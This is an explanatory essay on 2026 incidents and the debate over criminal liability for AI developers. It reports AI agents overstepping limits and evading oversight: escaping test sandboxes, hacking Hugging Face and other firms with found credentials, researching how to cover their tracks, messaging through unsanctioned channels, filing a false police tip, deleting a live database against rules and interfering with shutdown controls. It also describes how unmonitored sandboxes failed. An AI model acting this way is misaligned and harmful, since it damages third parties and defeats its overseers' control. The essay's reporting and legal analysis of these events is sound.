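# Calls to jail AI executives over the rogue agent incidents of 2026

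## What the AI agents did in 2026, and what a crime requires

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that some of their AI systems had entered other organisations' computers or misused their websites without permission. No employee had told the systems to do it. In response, commentators, legislators and state officials called for criminal penalties, and some asked for prison for the executives in charge. Whether anyone could be convicted depends on the details of each incident, especially what staff knew beforehand, and on old rules of criminal law about whose act counts and what state of mind that person must have had.

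### AI agents and the closed environments for testing them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent runs code or opens a website, reads the result and chooses its next step, sometimes continuing for a day or more without a person approving each action. The developer is the company that builds and trains the model, and the operator is whoever puts the agent to work. In most of the 2026 incidents, the same company was both developer and operator because it was testing its own model.

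Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and hacking is one of the main ones. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide secret information on another machine and tell the agent to break in and fetch it. Such a test needs a place where a successful attack hurts nobody. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's "sandboxes" as isolated virtual computers that limit the code a model can execute and keep its actions from reaching outside systems. For these tests, developers also switch off the filters that stop their public models from helping with cyberattacks, since testers learn little about a model's skill if a filter blocks every attempt. The agent then has instructions to attack and fewer safeguards than any customer's version, so safety depends heavily on the sandbox.

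### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI described what happened in a technical report published on 26 August. On 8 July agents got out of the sandbox and onto the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and on 10 July they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran commands on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

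The harm was mostly loss of confidentiality, plus the cost of cleaning up. Agents copied some private test data into public datasets. They also altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a release. Along the way, they used four accounts belonging to other people on four further services (OpenAI, 2026), and one agent took over a test application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's technology chief told Axios that the company's own platform was not compromised (*Scoop*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI brought in, put the number of agents involved at more than 700. According to The Jerusalem Post, they also found that the agents had done "extensive research" on covering their tracks.

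OpenAI had instructed the agents to attack test machines. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages they left for one another. OpenAI published fragments of the agents' written reasoning, including one in which an agent called an attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against its goal. A similar line in a human hacker's diary would be strong evidence for a conviction.

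Hugging Face detected the intruder first and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that the intruder was its own, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to check on its data. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. Staff realized on 20 July that the intruder was OpenAI's, and the company disclosed this on 21 July.

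The tests lacked two kinds of safeguard. OpenAI had deliberately left off the filters and other protections of its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag trouble, but it ran them on many training runs and not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The lack of monitoring looks worse for the company, because a monitor that only watches does not spoil a measurement, and OpenAI's account gives no comparable reason for leaving it off.

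### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the breach

For the question of guilt, the weeks before 8 July matter more than the breach itself. OpenAI's technical report contains these dates:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a channel OpenAI had not provided for that purpose, and saw cases of internet access that the rules of the test did not allow.
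- On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an internal server had failed under the load, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked credentials and began closing the routes they knew of.
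- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials twice in May, during unrelated work. The report does not mention any employee noticing at the time.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' message channel or understand its significance. The agents then got out through a flaw that nobody had known about, after OpenAI had closed the earlier ones. Still, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the report as an account of warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on, which is a fair reading. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post of the same day that they "should have".

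There are hints of earlier incidents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that one day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had described a different pre-release model, which it paused after the model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In a letter to OpenAI of 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list. The remark is anonymous and doesn't indicate how serious those incidents were, so it proves little by itself. If emails confirmed it, it would be about the most damaging fact a prosecutor could have.

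### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. It began on 23 July, found three break-ins the next day, and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. All three break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

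In the first case, the exercise's made-up target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a fuller account in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. In the third case, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

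In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. In that case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. It went undetected for about seven months, while the other three, the earliest from April, went undetected for up to three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing.

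These accounts include nothing like OpenAI's June and July alerts. Anthropic's staff had no warning that the exercises were reaching outside the test environment, but they also did not routinely check. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company conceded that it had relied largely on one defence, the set-up of the test environment, and that for most tests it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in published reports on its models, so it knew about the tendency, though not about the open connection.

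In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. But by September it had concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that their surroundings were real, and it called their conduct reckless. Anthropic was describing the models' behavior, whereas a court's finding of recklessness is about what a person knew.

Less is public about Meta and Google. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Associated Press) that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing for a model that got onto the internet and hacked another company, and that Google had made a similar disclosure. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's case involved three companies.

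On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its exercises. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute's later account, describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It reports that no harm resulted. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also been involved in incidents during outside testers' exercises, including the institute's. A law that punished whoever was running the agent would apply to the British government for incidents in the institute's exercises.

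### Government websites and the autumn disclosures

In September more incidents came to light, most of them found by outsiders. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that agents had turned the site into a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported that independent researchers had traced the activity to at least 12 more sites. These cases are much milder than the July breach. The behaviour did not amount to hacking, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026).

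On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. The company found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to private information and no changes to the commission's data. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a Department of Education site and failed (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The department found no sign of any effect. Transluce also listed activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of five states, some of which it could not clearly tie to OpenAI. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by then was routine research,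 in which agents looked up public facts to answer questions. An OpenAI agent also reached a government health site in Australia.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude, in tests and in internal use, had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and worked around restrictions to get at public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) identified the department as Philadelphia's. The tip dated from July, and the police there called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic rated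 the incidents as less severe than the earlier break-ins, briefed the White House, and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

### The act and the mental element

For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove two elements. The first is an act by the defendant, or a failure to act where the law imposed a duty to act. The second is the mental element, or *mens rea*, which is the state of mind that the definition of the crime requires.

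An AI system cannot be a defendant. It is not a legal person, it owns nothing a court could take as a fine, and a prison sentence would not punish it. Any theory of criminal liability for these incidents must therefore start from something a person or company did. At OpenAI, the possible acts are starting the ExploitGym runs without monitors, letting one continue on 27 June, and resuming the tests on 7 July. Fragments of the agents' reasoning do not prove that anyone at the company had the required state of mind, however incriminating they look. Criminal law can hold people responsible for crimes they commit through others. Someone who sends an unsuspecting child to carry a stolen wallet out of a shop is guilty of the theft. But the sender is guilty because they wanted the wallet, and nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face's data. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told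 Tucker that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

The two parts must also be present at the same time. Someone might be guilty of a break-in on 11 July because of what OpenAI's staff knew on 7 July, but not because of what the company learned on 20 July.

### The ladder from purpose to strict liability

Some states of mind are more blameworthy than others. American lawyers usually rank them with the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published in 1962 and that many states have copied in part. A dog and its owner can illustrate the ranking. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) described a Harvard project that also draws on animals, borrowing from medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers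 for them. Suppose a dog gets out of a yard and bites a postman.

An owner who sets a dog on the postman, wanting it to bite, acts with purpose. Purpose is the most culpable mental state, and nothing in the published record of any of the incidents comes close to showing it.

Knowledge is one step down. In this case the owner only wants the dog out of the house, but sees the postman at the gate and is practically certain what will happen. To show that OpenAI acted with knowledge, a prosecutor would need to prove that someone restarted the tests on 7 July while practically certain that agents would break into another company. The alerts of May and June fall well short of proving that.

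Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. The dog's owner would be reckless if the dog had got out before and he knew the latch was broken, thought about the risk, and left the latch alone because mending it would take an afternoon. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, was describing recklessness when he compared the developers, in Tucker's report, to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. OpenAI's conduct in early summer also exposes the company to an accusation of recklessness, because its staff had seen agents on the internet against the rules, had watched them take over an internal server, and had gone back to testing within two days.

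There are good answers to the charge. The risk that counts is the risk of the harm in question, and the staff had mostly seen damage to OpenAI's own network. They had also made repairs, and people who fix one weakness, only for the agent to find another, have not plainly ignored the danger. A prosecutor would reply that once the staff learned how hard the agent tried to escape, they should have stopped running it until someone had checked all of its containment. Since taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, a jury would also have to weigh the value of safety testing against the ease of waiting another week. The case is arguable and is the strongest one based on the disclosures, but it concerns one company out of four.

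Negligence requires no awareness of the risk. The owner never thought about the latch, though any sensible owner of that dog would have. Ordinary carelessness is enough for a lawsuit, while criminal negligence requires a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done. If Anthropic was at fault for its break-ins at any of these levels, it was through negligence. The company believed its tests were cut off from the internet, and by its own account a careful check of the connections beforehand would have helped to reveal that they weren't. Most serious crimes require more than negligence, and the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is written in terms of knowing and intentional conduct.

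Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires awareness of the risk, so a developer that reads its agents' transcripts is more exposed to that charge than one that never looks and can say it did not know. Courts can partly correct for this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Reviewing only a sample of transcripts, as Anthropic did, hardly meets that test.

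The lowest standard is strict liability, which requires no proof of the defendant's state of mind. If the law punishes any owner whose dog is loose in the street, an owner is guilty even if a storm blew down a sound gate. Legislatures mostly keep such offences for minor matters and for fields such as food safety, and the penalty is often a fine. If letting an agent break into someone's computer were a strict liability offence, the July cases would be easy to prosecute because no one would have to prove who saw what in May.

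### Suing, convicting a company, convicting a person

In much of the coverage, holding AI companies "accountable" can mean any of three proceedings, only one of which can lead to prison.

In a civil case, the injured party or a public authority sues and usually has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. A losing defendant must pay money or obey an order to change its conduct. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, and proving ordinary negligence might be enough. But it has shown little interest in suing, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation on the day of the disclosure.

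The state brings criminal cases and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant can be a company. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision involving the New York Central railroad, federal courts have held companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs. Courts generally also require that the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. The employee need not be senior. A company can't be jailed, so the penalty is a fine or probation with conditions.

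A corporation can also be liable when the relevant knowledge is scattered among its employees. Suppose a security firm owns the dog. The night keeper knows that the latch is broken and the day keeper knows that the dog bites, but neither knows both. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add up what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. OpenAI's situation in early July closely fits this pattern. One team knew about the agents' messages and forbidden internet access, but the team that decided how to respond to the compromised server did not. Other courts have been wary of the idea, particularly where the crime requires intent rather than knowledge.

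Prosecutors cannot use this kind of addition to convict an individual. They must prove that person's own act and own state of mind, and a chief executive is not guilty merely because an employee is. On the published facts, this weakens the case for jailing executives. The people with the clearest warning before the Hugging Face breach were a research team in May and the on-call staff of 27 June, so a charge of recklessness would fit an engineer on the night shift better than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But those facts come from OpenAI's report about itself, outside lawyers were closely involved in the response, and internal messages could show that others knew. Without such messages, a prosecutor seeking to convict an executive would need an offence that does not depend on what the executive knew. American law allows this in narrow circumstances under the responsible corporate officer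 doctrine, which applies to officers who had the power to prevent a violation and did not. Courts have confined it to certain public welfare offences, such as the sale of contaminated food.

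## Commentators who called for jail: the October report and the opinion pieces around it

Nicola Mawson (2026) reported on the incidents and companies' responses to them in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, published by the South African technology site ITWeb on 5 October 2026. The demand in the headline comes from Arthur Goldstuck, head of the research firm World Wide Worx. He found it amusing that AI companies police themselves, and said the only workable guardrails were ones with "serious consequences, like jail time". He didn't name an executive or an offence. According to the main picture's caption, the calls are aimed at "developers behind rogue AI agents". This is no clearer, because "developers" could mean companies, which a court can't jail, or engineers rather than the people in charge.

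Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, wanted negligent developers "held legally accountable", which could mean no more than a lawsuit. Mawson also reports that Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI. Much of the article is about technical remedies, such as a platform from the chip company Nvidia that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they overstep.

Mawson also cites a count of 30 incidents since 2022 from the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. They include break-ins, deleted files and databases, financial transactions, and agents' interference with shutdown controls. The figure is a poor guide to the number of possible crimes. Deleting a user's files may justify a lawsuit, but it is seldom a crime by anyone, because the agent has usually used access that the user gave it. The total also depends heavily on what counts as one incident, since Mawson separately reports 53 cases, disclosed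 by OpenAI, in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

Goldstuck was giving a reporter a quotation, and nobody should expect a legal theory from it. Several other commentators did try to supply one.

### Drunk drivers and AI executives

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, had made a much fuller case a week earlier in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026). He argues that AI executives know better than anyone that their product is dangerous, and that they stand to make a great deal of money from it. If they push ahead without the necessary safeguards and harm follows, he wants them to risk losing their fortunes and possibly spending years in prison. He assumes the threat would make them more careful. The version published by Resilience, *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them for it* (2026),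 also includes prison as a possibility alongside financial penalties.

Baker names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. He leaves out the heads of Meta and Google, which were among the four companies that disclosed break-ins in the summer, and includes Musk, whose company was not. So he is mostly warning the industry about a future disaster rather than choosing whom to prosecute for a past one. The column is unreliable where it mentions a recent incident. According to a picture caption, ChatGPT "recently hacked into two federal agencies' websites", but in its disclosure of 25 September, OpenAI described agents reading public information.

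The comparison with drunk driving covers two different crimes. The first is driving with a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, which is 0.08 per cent in every US state except Utah, where it is lower. This is a crime even on an empty road, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver felt drunk or drove badly. A first offence is usually a misdemeanour. The second crime is killing someone while driving drunk, which the state can charge as manslaughter or vehicular homicide and which can bring years in prison. Baker wants executives punished "if they mess up", so the penalties he has in mind belong to the second crime. But the comparison is attractive because of the first, which lets the state step in before anyone gets hurt.

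A legislature that modeled an AI offense on the alcohol limit for drivers would need a number, or at least a test as clear as one. The alcohol limit is based on a known relation between a driver's alcohol level and the risk of a crash. In the early 1960s, Robert Borkenstein and his colleagues compared the alcohol levels of drivers who had crashed in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with those of other drivers on the same roads, and found that the risk climbed steeply at higher levels. Nobody has established a similar relation for AI agents, because the known break-ins are too few and too different from one another.

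A legislature could instead make it a crime to test an agent with its cyber safeguards off unless someone has first checked that the agent has no route to the internet and a monitor is reading its output. An inspector could find a breach in a company's logs without waiting for a break-in. OpenAI would have broken this rule in July, because it ran its hacking tests without monitors. Anthropic would have broken it too, since nobody there had noticed the open connection. So would the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Legislators would presumably want an exception for government testers, and then perhaps for others with a good reason, and each exception would make it harder to tell from a simple check whether someone had broken the rule.

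The limit could instead apply to a model's capabilities. According to Mawson, OpenAI paused some work on Astra after tests indicated that the model could reach a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Astra was the first OpenAI model to get that label. But unlike a driver, who has no say in how the police calibrate a breathalyser, OpenAI defined the label and ran the tests itself. If the label brought criminal liability, companies would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

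The comparison with drunk driving also fits Altman poorly, because a drunk driver does both the drinking and the driving, and nothing in the published record shows that Altman decided to restart OpenAI's tests on 7 July. A chief executive is more like the owner of a haulage firm whose driver turns up drunk. The owner may well be guilty of something, but only if a prosecutor can show what the owner knew when the lorry set off.

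### Existing law and the prosecutors who might use it

Baker thinks existing laws cover the damage AI does, though he doesn't say which laws. David Krueger (2026) had named one in March, four months before the Hugging Face breach. In *Rogue AI is already here*, he argued that building systems that could go rogue and kill people was endangerment, and that prosecuting "anyone building such AI systems" should be an option. Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He pointed to three recent cases. One agent had published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another had deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she told it to stop, and a third, in China, had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

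Endangerment is probably the closest thing in existing law to drunk driving without a crash, because it requires no injury. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by recklessly doing something that puts, or may put, someone else in danger of death or serious injury. That definition is a problem for Krueger's proposal. By the companies' accounts, the July break-ins put nobody in physical danger. For a future system that might kill, a prosecutor would have to tie the danger to a specific act by the defendant and ask a jury to convict on a disputed forecast. Krueger holds that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but never that it is safe. On that view, almost everyone who builds advanced AI is endangering others. He would accept that conclusion, since he wants a worldwide shutdown of the work, but a court would be much slower to do so. Endangerment is also only a misdemeanour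 under the Code, so even a conviction would fall far short of the years in prison that Baker has in mind.

Baker's own examples are three imagined disasters:

- An agent hacks a city's traffic control system and people die in the crashes.
- An AI system falsifies clinical trial data, and regulators approve a drug that is useless or harmful.
- An agent gets into a bank's computers and scrambles its records beyond repair.

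The traffic case would be the easiest to prosecute under existing law. Recklessly causing a death is a serious crime in most states, whatever the means, so a prosecutor would not need a law about AI. An engineer or executive who had watched the agent break into other systems and let it keep running would be a plausible defendant. The other two cases are harder to prosecute, though the damage could be enormous. Fraud ordinarily requires someone who meant to deceive, and hacking requires someone who meant to gain access, but nobody in Baker's examples had either intent. He also cites a real near miss, in which the US Navy sent helicopters towards a Chinese cargo ship because of a false AI intelligence report and then called them back. The Navy was the operator in that incident, and nothing suggests that an agent exceeded its instructions.

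Baker looks to state prosecutors because he expects nothing useful from the federal ones under Todd Blanche, the attorney general. Blanche gave him grounds for this in September, when he said that some Justice Departments liked to regulate through prosecution but "that's not what we're doing", according to the anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller, quoted in Doug Belshaw's *Big Tech & AI* (2026). State cases also have an advantage Baker doesn't mention, since a president can pardon only federal crimes.

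Stoller agrees with Baker that the problem is enforcement, not a shortage of laws, but he is more pessimistic, writing that putting Altman on trial sounds like "a utopian fantasy". He would also prosecute different conduct. He says court documents show that OpenAI got around paywalls to collect New York Times articles, and that its president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice" when he heard about it. Stoller thinks this may have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Whether or not it did, people allegedly chose to do it and an executive allegedly knew. Criminal law handles such cases far more easily than a break-in that nobody ordered, so a prosecutor who wanted to put an AI executive on trial might have a better chance with this kind of case than with the rogue agent incidents.

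### Charging executives for whatever their agents do

*If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026), an opinion piece published by Common Dreams on 23 September, raises the possibility of the law treating an agent's crime as the executive's, so that prosecutors would not need to find a guilty person inside the company. It asks whether executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution "whenever an autonomous system they created" carried out a cyberattack or broke the law in some other way. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) demanded much the same in October: "Prosecute CEOs when their products break the law".

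Because it says "whenever", the piece makes no distinction between OpenAI, whose staff had seen agents on the internet against the rules, and Anthropic, whose staff believed the connection was closed. Its rule would also convict an executive who had done everything a careful person could do. American criminal law has no rule that broad for individuals, and even the responsible corporate officer doctrine is much narrower. The piece's title is therefore wrong if it means that prosecutors could bring such charges today. As a proposal for a new law, the piece is at least clear, though legislators would have to defend imprisoning people who were not at fault.

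In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Darryl Slabe (2026), a former lawyer who studies AI liability at ERA Cambridge, had argued in August that nobody knows whom to charge, because no existing offence squarely fits. A human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes. American law can attribute an employee's crime to a company, and English law can attribute a senior manager's, but an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager and has no guilty mind to attribute. Slabe is right about the agents' own acts, though a prosecutor could still build a case on what employees did.

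The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed closing the gap by treating a company's AI as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that a company's precautions would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which are expensive to prove. Slabe would prefer a new corporate offence, modelled on the British crime of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

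Under that offence, a court would examine the facts that matter in the July incidents. OpenAI would have to justify running hacking tests without the monitors it already had, and Anthropic would have to explain why nobody checked the connection. The offence would not cover the UK AI Security Institute, because it did not build the model. However, Slabe sets no figure for the threshold, and Hugging Face's losses might not reach it. Nobody would go to prison, because only the company could be guilty. Slabe expects few convictions and sees changed behaviour as the main benefit.

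In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) called for penalties on individuals, but only on those who knew of the risks. Tsetis co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis argues that executives should face consequences if they release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. The piece does not specify whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

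Most of that list describes real wrongdoing that a jury would understand, but it fits the summer's break-ins badly. The agents were being tested and were not on sale, and nothing published shows that the early warnings reached an executive.

A deeper problem with the proposal is that a rule punishing only executives who knew of a violation would protect those whose staff avoid emailing them bad news. When Tsetis ran Nutrafol under personal liability, he worried about risks that were on nobody's checklist and made sure that bad news reached him quickly. American food and drug law can have that effect because an officer can be guilty without having known of the violation.

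### Foreseeing a break-in and intending one

In *Why aren’t AI companies being charged for hacking?*, published on 12 October, the programmer Edaqa Mortoray (2026) tried to meet the hardest requirement, intent. Mortoray surveyed hacking laws across the G20 countries and found three common elements: someone gained or attempted access to a system, had no right to it, and intended the access. The companies admit the first two. Mortoray argues that they avoid prosecution by presenting the break-ins as the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous software, which removes the element of intent.

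Mortoray argues that the companies intended the break-ins because these were a foreseeable result of how they made the software, even though no one can predict a model's exact output. Companies choose the text a model learns from, and could leave out material on hacking just as OpenAI and Anthropic say they leave out material on weapons. They reward the outputs they want during training, decide which tools the model gets and whether it can reach the internet, and set numerical limits on what it can do. The companies involved have also advertised models for security work, which includes finding ways to break into systems.

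These choices prove that the companies wanted models that could hack, but not that anyone wanted Hugging Face hacked. A school that teaches locksmiths to open locks does not intend the burglary that one of them later commits. In the summer's cases there is also evidence against intent, since OpenAI built a sandbox, though a leaky one, and Anthropic believed that its tests had no internet access.

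Foreseeing a result can amount to intending it when the result is close to certain. The textbook example is a man who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He doesn't want to kill the crew, but he knows they will almost certainly die. English judges let a jury find intent in such a case if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. The Model Penal Code calls the same state of mind "knowledge". Mortoray's argument holds only if a break-in was that likely on the day the tests began, and a result can be "foreseeable" when it is far less likely than that.

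German law would suit Mortoray's argument better. Under the doctrine of conditional intent, German courts can find that a person intended a result if the person saw it as a real possibility and accepted it. Someone who saw the same possibility but seriously trusted that it wouldn't happen was only negligent. OpenAI's staff spent 5 to 7 July closing the escape routes they knew of, which looks more like misplaced trust than acceptance. German law also doesn't hold companies criminally liable, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person accepted the result.

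Mortoray also argues that intent carries over from one target to another, so someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in a different one still intended to hack. Courts do apply a rule like this to a gunman who aims at one person and kills another, but that gunman already intended a crime. If he had been shooting at a paper target on a licensed range, a court would have no intent to kill to transfer, and would ask how careless he had been. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company resembles the accident at the range, because Anthropic had authorised an attack on a made-up target with the same name.

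The part of Mortoray's case that still holds is useful to a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness. Mortoray wants companies to disclose in detail how they built their models, which they now keep private. If training records showed that a company had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, and that staff had noticed the agents doing this, those staff would find it harder to claim that the escape surprised them.

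Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington lab, thought in early August that a criminal case would probably fail. He said a defendant would have to be at least reckless, and he doubted that prosecutors could prove even that. He described recklessness as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway, which is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge. He spoke more than three weeks before OpenAI published what its staff had seen in May, June and early July. Those disclosures weaken his prediction, at least for OpenAI.

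*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the law professors Ayres and Balkin, describes the general problem behind Mortoray's argument. Present AI agents do not have intentions in the way people do, so where liability depends on intention, there may be harm for which nobody is liable. Mortoray tries to solve this by locating the intention in the company. Slabe's offence does not require intention, and is the more promising approach to break-ins that nobody wanted.

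### The argument over the word "rogue"

Several critics thought the language of the coverage was already helping the companies. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argued that the word "rogue" treats software as human, which makes for good headlines but hinders understanding. In *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, Fabio Goncalves De Oliviera of Henley Business School also urged scepticism about the story that the models had gone rogue.

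The historian Jill Lepore's essay "Is A.I. Above the Law?", in The New Yorker of 28 September, drew a similar complaint. In *The Perp Walk* (2026), Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, agreed with Lepore that companies' private promises about safety cannot replace public law. But he objected to calling the agents "outlaws", because the label centres the story on a defendant who can't be tried and draws attention away from the people who built the systems and gave them access.

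Markus Brinsa made the accusation most directly in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). His main example is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete PocketOS's live database and backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke the written safety rules PocketOS had given it, but it could delete the data only because people had left a powerful token where the agent could find it and the cloud platform required no confirmation. Brinsa argues that an agent's power always comes from access that somebody supplied.

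Brinsa also reports a 25 September speech by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and said that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, records later showed it had followed its instructions. Brinsa points out that this doesn't match the PocketOS case. It doesn't match the July break-ins either, unless telling a system to attack a test machine counts as telling it to attack Hugging Face. Ferguson's agency can't bring criminal charges itself, so his remarks matter mainly for civil enforcement.

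The critics are right that "rogue" is a poor excuse, but dropping the word might not help convict anyone. If an agent is only a tool, a prosecutor has to find the person who misused it and prove that person's state of mind, which is where the cases against executives are weakest. Taking the word literally could be worse for the companies. An American company can be guilty of a crime committed by an employee who was disobeying orders. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Hilton hotel company because a purchasing agent had threatened a supplier, against company policy and his manager's instructions. If courts accepted Diamantis's proposal and treated AI agents as employees, "it went rogue" would be no defence. Krueger uses the word as an accusation, since he thinks that building something able to go rogue is the crime.

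Neely's practical suggestion would help a future prosecutor more than a change of vocabulary would. He argues that before deploying an agent, executives should be able to say who can restrict its tools, who can stop it, who must detect and report a breach, and who bears the loss, and should check that those people have the authority. A company that followed this advice would probably have fewer accidents. It would also already have a written record of who could have stopped the agent, and investigators would start with that person.

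## Prosecution under the US computer hacking law

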